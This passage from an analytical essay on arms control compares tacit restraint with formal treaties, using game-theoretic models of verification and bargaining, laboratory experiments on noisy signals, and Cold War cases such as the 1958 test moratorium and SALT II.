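A could also discourage imitation by offering less in return. If A rewarded B's cut by building 1 unit less for a year instead of stopping, a cut of 1.1 units would be enough to keep a hostile state from matching it. *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* argues that, in general, strong reciprocity gives hostile states more reason to cooperate, which makes their cooperation weaker evidence of good intentions. Weaker reciprocity makes cooperation more informative but gives up some of the short-term restraint a hostile rival would have offered. A state that mainly wants fewer weapons next year should lean toward strong reciprocity, while a state deciding whether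 to scrap weapons it cannot easily replace has more use for the information that weaker reciprocity provides.

Continued building is not good evidence of hostility when both sides choose their strategies. In one version of Fearon's model, a state that wants only security faces a greedy one that values conquest, and each knows what the other wants. The state that wants security arms more on average because it needs weapons to deter an attack, while the greedy state has no reason to pay for a large army it won't be able to use. An outsider who assumed that the state building faster was the aggressor would often be wrong.

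### Keeping an agreement instead of slowing a race

*Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (Downs and Rocke, 1990) considers how states can maintain arms agreements as well as slow or halt races. According to the publisher's description of the 2025 edition, tacit bargaining is "especially germane" to keeping treaties in force. Two states with a working treaty start from restraint, so the main danger is the deterioration that the 1987 simulation excluded.

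Fearon groups the book with models that treat an arms race as a repeated prisoner's dilemma and an arms control agreement as one of its cooperative equilibria. Using equilibria avoids the problem of a rival that follows a fixed rule even when it could do better. Fearon objects that in these models weapons do not accumulate from one period to the next and neither state can attack.

The 1987 simulation tracks accumulated weapons, but a state's best increase is the same whether it is level with its rival or far behind. Fearon's condition for a successful attack shows why this matters when forces are small. If an attacker needs 1.5 times the defender's forces and each side starts with 5 units, the trial stop that gives A a loss of 7.8 in the table would leave A open to conquest. After two years, B would have 9 units to A's 5.

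## When tacit restraint does better than a treaty, and when it does worse

A state that would be in danger if it cut its forces first can propose a treaty under which both sides cut together. Supporters of unwritten restraint reply that most treaties need inspections, which can expose a state's weaknesses, and that treaties are slow to negotiate and awkward to change.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

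Two rivals could both save money by agreeing to the outcome an arms race would have produced and skipping the race. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for why they don't, is incomplete, because a state can show that it is complying by letting its rival inspect. They argue that the obstacle is the other information an inspection reveals. An inspector who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

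In their model, state A watches state B, which can secretly try to arm. Every year the two divide something worth 1, such as influence over a disputed region. An attempt to arm costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. A learns of a success at once but notices a failed attempt only with probability τ. If A catches B, the deal ends and the two fall back into an arms race or a war. B keeps to the deal only if

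δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

The right side is B's expected gain from trying to arm. W is the value of the future to B once it is newly armed, and V is that value if the deal has collapsed. S is what the two states save by avoiding the race, and so the most that A can offer B for complying. B loses that reward if its attempt succeeds, or if the attempt fails and A notices. Coe and Vaynman call the lowest detection rate that satisfies this condition the "transparency requirement."

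Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.95, so the whole future is worth 20. An arms race would give each state 9.5 and waste the remaining 1. An attempt by B to arm costs 0.2 and succeeds one time in ten, and success would raise B's share to 16. A must then notice at least 38 percent of failed attempts.

If A's satellites and spies detect only 20 percent of violations, B has to admit inspectors. B then needs to know that A will not exploit what they learn, which is the security requirement. In the example, the deal fails if inspections raise A's payoff from an arms race above about 10.06. Suppose that any advantage A gains in a race from the inspections is an equal loss to B. If every 10 percentage points of extra detection are worth 0.1 to A, any detection rate from 40 to 76 percent will support a deal. If they are worth 0.3, B would cheat below 47 percent and A would abandon the deal above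 39 percent, so no level of inspection works.

If inspections revealed only whether B was complying, a deal would always be possible, however much B stood to gain by cheating. Without a deal, B refuses inspectors even when A already knows that B is arming. Coe and Vaynman explain in the appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that openness would only weaken B's position in a conflict. So a refusal is poor evidence that a state is hiding something forbidden.

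Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but American intelligence had missed much of its nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War and could not confirm that the work had stopped. Adequate inspections would have had to cover Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that both concealed the weapons programs and protected him. The United States was meanwhile helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at those sites, and Washington took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off between verifying Iraq's disarmament and protecting Saddam. That may overstate the trade-off's role, since a government that wanted Saddam gone had reasons to reject a deal that kept him in power.

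Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of air and land forces because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The head of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which was counting on a British guarantee against German attack. France would not accept limits without inspections, because it could not otherwise be sure Germany was still weak. The powers did agree to limit large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them.

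The superpowers followed a similar pattern. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but the SALT I agreements of 1972 succeeded after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos. The intermediate-range missiles under discussion in the 1980s were small and mobile, so satellites were not enough to monitor them. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that it could not accept such inspections itself. It settled for access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

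Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races in these three settings account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off explains, because other obstacles were present in the same races.

### What a state can see for itself

The trade-off is an argument against inspectors, but a treaty does not have to include them. The naval treaties and SALT I were written agreements that each side monitored with its own intelligence. Rivals who rely on unwritten restraint need the same transparency and have to get it from their own intelligence too. In the example where A notices only 20 percent of failed attempts, B gains by trying to arm whether or not it has signed a treaty.

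False alarms make the requirement harder to meet. In Coe and Vaynman's model, A can miss an attempt to arm but never sees one that didn't happen. They expect that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results qualitatively, but it matters a great deal in the example. If a false alarm ends the deal for good and there is a 2 percent chance of one each year, A must notice 59 percent of failed attempts instead of 38 percent. With a 5 percent chance, it must notice 90 percent. At 6 percent, even perfect detection is not enough, because B expects to lose its reward before long anyway and has little reason to protect it.

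The naval treaties also show how much a rival can conceal about large, visible weapons. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, cite evidence that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent larger than announced. The battleship *Yamato* was nearly twice its announced weight, although Japan had left the treaties before construction began. The United States also broke the rules, building two aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons under a limit of 33,000. British officials had been right that nobody could hide a battleship, but a ship's weight is harder to verify than its existence. States relying on their own intelligence do better with limits on the number of large objects than with limits on size or quality.

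### Haggling over terms

Rivals that can monitor a deal must still agree on its terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, divides cooperation into a bargaining phase, in which states settle the terms, and an enforcement phase, in which they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A long shadow of the future makes cheating less attractive during enforcement, but it also makes both sides bargain harder, because they will live with the terms for longer.

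In the model, two deals are available and each state prefers a different one, though both would rather have either deal than none. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give in, and meanwhile both bear the cost of having no agreement. Let x and y be the first state's yearly payoffs from the deal it prefers and from the other deal, where the two states' payoffs from any deal add up to 1. Let c₁ and c₂ be their yearly costs without a deal, and r the rate at which they discount the future. If neither gives in at the outset, the average wait for agreement is

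(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

In the next table, deals split the benefit 0.8 to 0.2, each state loses 0.5 a year without a deal, and a state that cheats gets a payoff of 2 a year until its rival reacts.

| Yearly discount rate | Longest detection lag at which either deal holds | Average wait for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 years | 2.1 years |
| 10% | 3.3 years | 4.3 years |
| 5% | 6.6 years | 8.6 years |
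| 1% | 33 years | 43 years |

Halving the discount rate doubles the detection lag that a deal can survive, but it also doubles the wait for a deal. The wait is much shorter if each side loses more without a deal. If each loses 5 a year, the wait falls to about one year at a 5 percent discount rate.

The model also has equilibria in which one side gives way immediately, so delay is not inevitable. In bargaining models, states that know each other's costs and can propose any compromise usually agree at once. When they don't know each other's costs, a state may hold out to prove that the race hurts it less than its rival thinks.

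Fearon reads the early Cold War this way. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista had concluded that American officials in the 1950s were in deadlock, meaning that they preferred an unconstrained race to any agreement they could get. But Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". He considered the race costly and expected better terms if the United States waited. A state that is holding out for better terms rejects current offers, as a deadlocked state does, but will eventually accept one.

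The test ban talks had both kinds of obstacle. The superpowers spent six years negotiating a treaty to ban all nuclear tests but could not agree on how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow. When an American envoy promised that inspectors would not spy, Nikita Khrushchev replied, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese." In 1963 they settled for a treaty that still allowed underground tests, because each side could detect tests anywhere else without inspectors.

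It is less clear that unwritten restraint avoids the haggling. Fearon's model covers any lasting arrangement, written or not, and a state can hold out for better terms by building missiles as well as by refusing to sign. Tacit bargaining is quicker when there is one conspicuous place to stop, such as no tests at all. It is also quicker when the arrangement will be brief, because states have less reason to hold out over the terms. President Putin's 2025 proposal to keep to the old treaty limits for one more year had both advantages. But a state also has less to lose by breaking an arrangement that is about to end.

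### Adjusting restraint without a formal breach

Kenneth Adelman, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency under President Reagan, discussed restraint without signed agreements in *Foreign Affairs* in the winter of 1984–85. *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* cites his article as one view of how cooperative tacit bargaining worked between the superpowers. The idea was that the two sides could hold back in parallel. Such restraint is easy to adjust, because a state that sees something worrying can resume one program and keep holding back on the others, without accusing its rival of a breach or withdrawing from a treaty.

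Partial withdrawal, like partial matching, also limits the damage from a mistake. If a false alarm leads a state to quit a treaty, both sides may return to an unrestricted race.

But treaties can have some of this flexibility too. Many have clauses for withdrawal or periodic renegotiation, and a signatory that suspects cheating can slow its own reductions before it considers leaving. Tacit bargaining continues after a treaty is signed, as *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* recognizes. Coe and Vaynman criticize the book for assuming that monitoring will sometimes miss cheating, when states could choose to monitor more closely. But they also explain why states often refuse closer monitoring, so a treaty's members will usually have to manage some uncertainty.

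Unwritten restraint is flexible, so when a state resumes one program, its rival cannot easily tell whether it is making a limited adjustment or starting a buildup. A treaty that specifies what members may do makes the difference easier to see.

### What counts as a violation

Suppose A and B have an unwritten understanding, and A responds if its estimate of B's yearly additions exceeds 2 units. As before, the estimates have a standard deviation of 1 unit. If both think the understanding allows no additions and B complies, A still responds 2.3 percent of the time. If B thinks it may add 1 unit a year and does so, A responds 16 percent of the time, even though B believes it is complying.

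Writing the terms down prevents disputes over what they cover only if the wording is clear. The Washington Naval Treaty restricted fortifications in the Pacific but did not define "naval base" or "fortification", which left room for dispute over what Japan was building on its islands there.

A treaty can also make private signals public, through data exchanges, joint inspections or a commission where members discuss what they have seen. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, two peaceful states recover from a false alarm much more easily when both know that it happened. But a state may prefer to keep its evidence to itself. Announcing that a rival has cheated can encourage others to cheat, or show the rival how to avoid detection next time, according to work by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson that Coe and Vaynman cite. An international inspectorate could keep the evidence private and report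 only whether each state is complying, but members would have to trust it, and the CIA had penetrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq.

### How talk can stop a race that fear would start

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows how much harm a little uncertainty about motives can do. In its model, two states decide once, at the same time, whether to arm. Arming costs each state an amount c that only it knows. A state that arms alone gains μ before subtracting c, and its unarmed rival loses d. Any state with c below μ arms whatever its rival does, while the others have assurance preferences.

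If a state thinks its rival will arm with probability p, it arms when

c < (1 − p)μ + pd.

Suppose c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, with μ = 0.02 and d = 1.25. Then only 2 percent of states will arm whatever their rival does. But a 2 percent risk of facing one of them makes any state with a cost below 0.045 arm too. Every state can work this out, so the risk rises to 4.5 percent, which makes states with costs up to 0.075 arm. The share that arms then rises to 11 percent, then 16 percent, and reaches 100 percent after about a dozen steps. An arms race is the only equilibrium, even though in 96 percent of pairs both states would like joint restraint best.

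The reasoning spreads this far only if the probability that a state's cost is below c is at least c/d for every possible c. It stops early if states with low costs are rare enough, or if everyone knows that one of the two states prefers peace.

If each state can announce that it is a dove or a hawk before deciding whether to arm, Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which some call themselves hawks, even though every state wants its rival unarmed. The states most eager to arm pose as doves, hoping to find their rival unarmed. States with slightly higher costs of arming call themselves hawks because they care most about matching what their rival does. Two states that say they are hawks both hold back, while a declared hawk and a declared dove both arm, so a declared hawk always knows what to expect. The remaining states, the large majority, say they are doves and hold back if they hear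 the same. Because the declared hawks have separated themselves, there is a gap in the range of costs among the declared doves, and fear stops spreading at that gap.

In the example, the chance that both states hold back is zero without talk and 56 percent with it. If μ is a tenth as large, so that 0.2 percent of states are committed to arming, the chance with talk is 81 percent. With 0.02 percent, it is 93 percent. Baliga and Sjöström prove that talk can come close to eliminating the race, but in this example it does so only if committed armers are extremely rare.

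Their argument supports talking more than treaties. In their model, a treaty is only another message because no court can enforce it, so two states could exchange the same messages without signing anything. They also point out that talk does not help in a prisoner's dilemma, or when the problem is a faulty warning system.

### When fear of starting a race restrains both sides

When states face each other only once, arming cannot provoke a race because the rival has no later period in which to respond. *Arms Races and War* (Balsgaard 2016) repeats a version of Baliga and Sjöström's game indefinitely. States hold back until one of them arms, and after that every state arms permanently except pacifists, whose cost of arming exceeds d. If the discount factor is above one-half, no state with assurance preferences arms first, and even some states that would arm in a single encounter hold back for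 fear of setting off a race.

The table gives the share of states that arm at the start when costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, μ = 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.95.

| Share of pacifists | Arm in a single encounter | Arm first in the repeated game |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 25% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 17% | 5.7% |

In the repeated game, more pacifists lead to more arming, because pacifists never retaliate and a state that arms first is therefore more likely to go unpunished. They reduce arming only in a single encounter, where each state has less to fear.

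In this model, rivals can hold back without a treaty or any communication, which makes the model the best formal reply to Baliga and Sjöström. But they must observe each other accurately, because a single false alarm would start the permanent race. Balsgaard suggests that fear of starting a race helps explain why so few countries acquired nuclear weapons after 1945. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and American pressure are competing explanations, and the model cannot separate their effects from those of fear.

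### Matching the method to the obstacle

Downs and colleagues (1985) compared how well unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation could slow arms races that differed in the rivals' preferences and in the sources of uncertainty. They drew on nineteenth- and twentieth-century races that did not end in war.

Which approach can work depends largely on the rivals' preferences. In an assurance game, a visible unilateral step may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side needs to make its restraint conditional on the other's. In deadlock, the rival wants nothing that conditional restraint or a treaty limited to arms can offer.

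The best response also depends on why rivals are uncertain. If governments misrepresent what they are building, actions that require a sacrifice are more convincing than statements. If intelligence is poor, inspections or data exchanges can supply the missing information. If a rival misreads a government's motive, the government may need to explain it in words. A government that does not fully control its forces can admit to an unauthorized program and stop it.

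Even a purely defensive unilateral step can lead a rival to build more weapons. Downs and colleagues consider a state whose new defenses make each of its rival's weapons 10 percent less effective. The rival now needs about 10 percent more weapons to do the same damage, which makes that damage about 10 percent more expensive, so it may settle for less. It builds more weapons than before if it settles for 5 percent less damage, but fewer if it settles for 15 percent less.

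Fearon lists this study among those in which states failed to cooperate because they could not agree on terms, not because they doubted the other would keep its word. He also warns that such evidence is biased, because states that expect cheating seldom begin serious talks. Records of negotiations therefore contain plenty of haggling over terms and relatively little about enforcement.

### Why high compliance proves little

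A similar problem affects the most obvious evidence for treaties, that states usually keep them. Abram Chayes, Antonia Handler Chayes and other scholars found that compliance is generally good even though punishment is rare, and attributed most violations to unclear terms or limited capacity. In their 1996 article, Downs and colleagues compare this with a school official who cuts orchestra rehearsals and finds that the players make no more mistakes. The orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments may likewise comply because the treaties they sign mostly require what they would have done anyway.

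SALT II fits this description. It required cuts in launchers and bombers, but it let each side increase its multiple-warhead missiles by 40 percent and its total weapons by 50 to 70 percent. The later treaties on intermediate-range missiles and strategic arms went much further. Downs and colleagues hesitate to count them as deep cooperation, because the Soviet political system that would otherwise have built more weapons was about to disappear.

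Deeper agreements are harder to sustain because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits. In the simplified arms race, both states add 2 units a year. If they agree to add half a unit less, a state that cheats for one year gains 0.25, then loses 1.75 for each year back in the old race. If they agree to stop building entirely, it gains 4 by cheating, then loses 4 for each year back in the race. Making the cut four times as large therefore makes the temptation sixteen times as large but little more than doubles the punishment. In Downs and colleagues' tariff example, two periods of punishment can sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than 37 percent.

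Fearon doubts that weak enforcement was the main obstacle to arms control in the early Cold War. If it had been, leaders would have felt trapped and worked hard to improve verification. But Dulles supported Eisenhower's 1955 "Open Skies" proposal for mutual aerial surveillance largely to deflect public pressure for disarmament.

Two states that build little under an unwritten understanding may not have wanted to build more, and the same doubt applies to states that comply with a treaty. A fair comparison would measure how much each arrangement changed what states would otherwise have built, which cannot be inferred from compliance rates or quiet periods.

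### Conditions that favor each

A treaty without inspectors is often a reasonable compromise, because it defines the limits without exposing secrets. If a state's own intelligence is inadequate and inspectors would learn too much, neither a treaty nor unwritten restraint is likely to last.

| Condition | Favors unwritten restraint | Favors a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What each state can see unaided | Large objects that are easy to count | Too little to deter cheating, though inspectors could see enough |
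| What inspectors would learn | Much that would help in a war | Little beyond whether the state is complying |
| Possible terms | One conspicuous stopping point | Several plausible limits, or terms that need defining |
| Expected duration | Short, or likely to need frequent adjustment | Long enough to repay a slow negotiation |
| Evidence of a buildup | Both sides already see the same signals | Signals are private, but the states are willing to share them |
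| Fear about motives | Each state expects that arming would start a race | Each might arm out of fear, and talk could reassure both |
| Size of the cuts | Close to what each state would do anyway | Deep, with members willing to punish violations |

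## Evidence from experiments and past arms races

Experiments give cleaner evidence than past arms races on how people handle noisy signals, because experimenters set the error rate and know who actually defected. Historians often learn what each government had built only decades later, and its intentions even later. However, the subjects in experiments are mostly students playing for small sums.

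### Repeated games with errors

Fudenberg and colleagues had 384 people at Harvard play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a computer reversed some of their moves. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner between 3 and 8, depending on the session. Each game lasted about eight rounds. Players knew when the computer had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed their partner's.

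When the computer reversed one move in eight, people cooperated 32 percent of the time if the benefit was too small for a cooperative equilibrium to exist, and 49 to 61 percent if it was larger. At the largest benefit, they cooperated 78 percent of the time without errors, 82 percent when one move in sixteen was reversed, and 59 percent at one in eight. Players were also slower to retaliate when errors were possible. After a partner's first defection, 42 percent kept cooperating in the error-free game, compared with 77 percent at one error in sixteen moves and 66 percent at one in eight. Many said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was a mistake.

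The next table shows the shares and payoffs of some of the strategies at the largest benefit and the higher error rate. The shares are estimates from players' choices, and the payoffs are what each strategy would earn on average against the whole group.

| Strategy | Share of players | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliate only after two defections in a row | 20% | 29.7 |
| Tit-for-tat | 7% | 29.0 |
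| Always cooperate | 6% | 28.1 |
| Defect forever after one defection | 4% | 24.0 |
| Always defect | 23% | 21.0 |

Tit-for-tat earned only about 2 percent less than the best strategy in use, so its weakness under error did little harm over eight rounds. Players who never forgave or never cooperated had the large losses. Lenient players were also lucky in their opponents, because nobody seems to have tried defecting first and then playing the lenient strategy. Someone who did so would have earned slightly more than anyone else, and a rival state with a planning staff might try it. In 2016, Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study by Fudenberg and colleagues.

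Both players in that experiment saw the same moves, so the signals were public. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) compared perfect, public and private signals with the same expected payoffs. In the 2015 version of the study, 206 people in New York played games of about ten rounds, and noisy signals were wrong 10 percent of the time. In the last four games of each session, players cooperated 46 percent of the time with perfect signals, 58 percent with public ones and 46 percent with private ones. The difference between public and private signals was not statistically significant.

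This is a much better result for private signals than the theory suggests. One reason may be that many players considered several signals together. About a fifth of those with private signals seem to have kept a running tally, adding a point for each good signal and subtracting one for each bad signal, and cooperated as long as the tally was not negative. This rule resembles a threshold on a rival's total additions. But after every game, Aoyagi and colleagues showed both players the full record of choices and signals, which governments rarely get. Players could therefore learn how often they had misjudged a partner.

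People also seem to react more strongly to accurate signals. Aoyagi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Matsushima and Toyama in which a bad signal reduced cooperation more when errors were rarer. A standard equilibrium for private signals predicts the opposite, but the result fits Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, where an alarm leads a peaceful state to arm only if the detector is good. Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2016) estimate in *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* that a significant proportion of their subjects played versions of generous tit-for-tat.

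### What talking adds

Dvorak and Fehrler (2018), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, let some of 458 participants chat before the first round of each game, others before every round, and others not at all. When information was imperfect, one in ten signals about the other player's move was wrong. With a single chat at the start, nearly everyone began by cooperating, but over eleven rounds cooperation fell by 31 percentage points with public signals, 35 with private signals, and 10 with perfect information. When players could chat before every round, it fell by 8 points with public signals and less than 1 with private signals.

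Many players used the chat to report truthfully what they had seen, which supports Acemoglu and Wolitzky's suggestion that rivals should share what they observe about each other. Cooperation was highest where players could renegotiate every round, which is evidence against the worry that a hotline would weaken deterrence by letting rivals cancel punishments. Unlike states, however, the students had no intelligence sources to protect, and reporting a bad signal did not teach their partner how to hide the next defection.

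Two observers may tend to make the same mistake, so one's noisy signal can also help predict the other's. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) gave players signals whose correlation depended on what both had done, which in theory can help sustain cooperation. Many players took the correlation into account, but they cooperated no more than a control group, whose members were more lenient.

### When players can see who is weaker

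Unlike these games, the one in *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) lets a player destroy the other. In the study, 228 students in Australia played in pairs for 13 rounds. In each of the first twelve, a player earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars and could buy one "rocket" for a dollar. A player could also pay 1.50 to strike. If the attacker had more rockets, the victim lost all earlier earnings and 90 percent of later ones. If the two had equal numbers, both lost this much. A strike never earned the attacker anything, so players who cared only about money should have bought no rockets and never struck.

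One player struck in 13 of 29 pairs when players could see each other's arsenals, but in only 3 of 29 when the arsenals were hidden, and one of those 3 strikes was an accident. Hiding the arsenals did not reduce spending on rockets, which averaged 7.60 dollars a player, compared with 7.22 when they were visible. In van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's model, by contrast, states buy fewer weapons when they can see each other's.

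The difference probably comes from the rule that a side with any lead in arms wins if it attacks. In Fearon's terms, M is just above 1, so seeing the other side's arsenal reveals whether an attack would succeed. In nine of the 17 pairs where a visible gap opened, one side struck immediately. The experiment is therefore better evidence about weapons that could win a war at once than about arsenals that can survive a first strike. It gives some support to Coe and Vaynman's view that inspections can be dangerous.

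In another version, one player started half a rocket ahead, so the two could never be level. Strikes occurred in 21 of 30 pairs. When the players could also divide 7 dollars between them each round, they had something besides safety to lose from a strike, and strikes occurred in 7 of 26 pairs. Spending on rockets changed little, and many pairs still bought them.

### Falling behind in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), players chose each round between safe development of a technology, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, or 50 in a tie. A winner then risked losing everything. This risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90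 percent, depending on the group.

Players had a strong incentive to take one risk even at the highest maximum. In a nine-round race against a rival that was always safe, a player could win the prize by being unsafe in a single round, with a 10 percent risk of losing it. Taking that risk was worth about 99 units, compared with 59 for staying safe and tying.

Both predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60 percent, and players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The results on rivalry come from analyses the researchers added later, using 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest result is that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so. In the simpler versions of the analysis, the odds more than doubled.

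The evidence that falling behind leads players to make unsafe choices, the effect in the title, is weaker than the evidence that they copy a rival. After a round in which both players had chosen safely, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but this result was barely significant and lost significance when the analysis left out the player's first move. After a player's own unsafe choice, being behind lowered the estimated odds of another. The players saw each other's choices without error, so the experiment cannot show how they would have reacted to a false signal that a rival had chosen unsafely.

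### How wrong estimates of Soviet forces were

Governments have had to act on much worse information than most laboratory subjects. In 1955 the Soviet air force flew the same few heavy bombers past foreign observers in Moscow more than once, and American analysts concluded that production was well under way. In a 1958 national intelligence estimate, analysts projected that the Soviet Union could field 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later. After satellites had photographed more of the country, a September 1961 estimate put the number of launchers at 10 to 25, which was still too high.

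| Soviet force | American forecast | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range bombers in 1960 | About 800, forecast in 1956 | Fewer than 200 |
| Intercontinental missiles in 1961 | Perhaps 500, forecast in 1958 | About 4 launchers |
| Warheads on such missiles in the mid-1980s | Up to 14,000, forecast in the 1970s | About 6,400 |

Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) attributes the last forecast to some intelligence projections of the time, so it may not have been the official best guess. It was not absurd when analysts made it, since the Soviet Union was adding about 500 warheads a year to these missiles.

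Between these overestimates, American officials underestimated Soviet forces for a decade. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared 51 forecasts that American defense secretaries had given Congress in the 1960s and early 1970s with the forces the Soviet Union later deployed. In 42 cases, the actual number exceeded the top of the forecast range.

Downs and Rocke gave their simulated states a constant bias toward overestimating the rival's arms. The American record suggests that the direction of the error can change within a few years, so a government that corrected for its last mistake could make the next one worse. An analyst who had learned from the missile gap to discount alarming forecasts would have badly underestimated the Soviet missile buildup of the late 1960s.

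Most of these errors were also errors of prediction. By the mid-1960s analysts could count Soviet missile silos quite well from satellite images, but the images could not show how many more silos Soviet leaders planned to dig. The models mostly treat the signal as an estimate of what a rival has built. But a government ordering a weapon that takes five years to deploy has to estimate what the rival will have by then, which is harder, and better cameras help only a little.

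### Did the superpowers react to each other?

If each state responds to the other, as in Richardson's equations, then a rise in Soviet military spending should predict a rise in American spending soon afterwards, even after allowing for American spending the year before. Several researchers found little sign of this. Kugler, Organski and Fox concluded in *Deterrence and the Arms Race* (1980) that each superpower's spending on nuclear forces followed its own past spending, not its rival's. Charles Ostrom had found in 1977 that a model based on reaction to the Soviet Union forecast American military budgets no better than one based on bureaucratic routine.

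Other tests did find a reaction. Ostrom and Robin Marra reported in 1986 that American defense budgets responded to estimates of Soviet spending, public opinion and the government's finances.

The record of weapons building is similarly mixed. The United States stopped at 1,054 intercontinental missiles in 1967, while the Soviet Union, then well behind, kept building and had about 1,500 by 1972. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, said of the Soviet Union in 1979, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, likewise argues against the belief that rivals will hold back if the United States does. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, agreed with Wohlstetter that the term "arms race" "misleads as much as it informs", but also described each superpower as "almost desperately attentive"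 to the other's weapons programs.

A state can watch its rival closely and show no visible reaction for several reasons, only some of which are evidence against models of reciprocity. One reason is poor data. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet output going to defense, mainly because it had misjudged what Soviet weapons cost to make. If errors in a spending series vary as much as true spending does, a simple statistical test will show a reaction only half as strong as the real one.

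Another reason is that states may react to what they expect. John Williams and Michael McGinnis argued in 1988 that if each government anticipates the other's budget, last year's figures will add nothing to the prediction, and they found American and Soviet data consistent with this. Successful deterrence would also leave little reaction to measure. Under the threshold rule with a threshold of 2 units, 30 years of restraint would have an even chance of passing without an alarm. A researcher studying those years would find no reaction, even though the threat of one kept both sides restrained.

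These explanations reconcile the results with the idea that the superpowers influenced each other, but they also make that idea hard to refute. The tests are stronger evidence against specific rules of response. If the United States and the Soviet Union had matched each other's budgets, fully or proportionally, with a delay of a year or two, the pattern should have shown up in most of these studies. The Cold War record therefore gives a government little reason to expect that cutting its own forces will automatically bring a cut in return.

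### Three cases of restraint without a ratified treaty

The Soviet Union announced a halt to nuclear testing in March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests. In August the United States and Britain offered to stop at the end of October, when talks on a test ban were due to open, and they finished their own series before then. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November. President Eisenhower said that this released the United States from its offer, but he in effect let this first defection pass by not resuming tests, and the Soviet tests stopped.

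For almost three years the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out no known nuclear tests. Each could readily detect large explosions in the atmosphere, but not small ones underground. American scientists also used a gap in the rules to run a few dozen secret experiments with nuclear yields of less than a pound of TNT. The halt ended in August 1961, when the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. It exploded a bomb two days later, and the United States tested underground within two weeks. Soviet leaders had prepared a long series of tests in advance and judged it worth more than continued restraint, so the halt did not end because of a false alarm.

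The SALT II treaty on long-range nuclear forces lasted longer in practice, although the US Senate never ratified it. Presidents Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in 1979. President Reagan had called it "fatally flawed", but in 1982 he said the United States would not undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. Both sides then retired older missiles and submarines as new ones entered service, and each could see the other's retirements by satellite. The United States dismantled a missile submarine in 1985 to stay under one of the treaty's ceilings.

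However, the limits that both governments kept were mostly easy to meet. Ratifying the treaty would have required the Soviet Union to cut its missiles and bombers from about 2,500 to 2,250, which it did not do. The two governments also argued about whether a new Soviet missile was a permitted update of an old one. Reagan cited Soviet violations when he abandoned the limits in 1986, and that November the United States went slightly over one of them. The Soviet Union said it would keep to the limits for the time being, and no rapid buildup followed.

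In 1991 the two governments made much deeper cuts without signing anything. On September 27, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from around the world, destroy about 2,150 of their warheads and take tactical weapons off its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin extended them for Russia in January 1992.

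The American and Soviet pledges of 1991 to cut tactical nuclear weapons are the clearest case of one side responding to the other, but also the case where each side could observe the least of what the other had. Outside estimates of the number of Soviet tactical warheads that year ran from 12,000 to almost 22,000, and the pledges included no inspections. American officials later complained that Russia had not finished the promised cuts to its ground forces' tactical nuclear weapons. The pledges never formally ended, though Russia's decision in 2023 to station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus went against their spirit.

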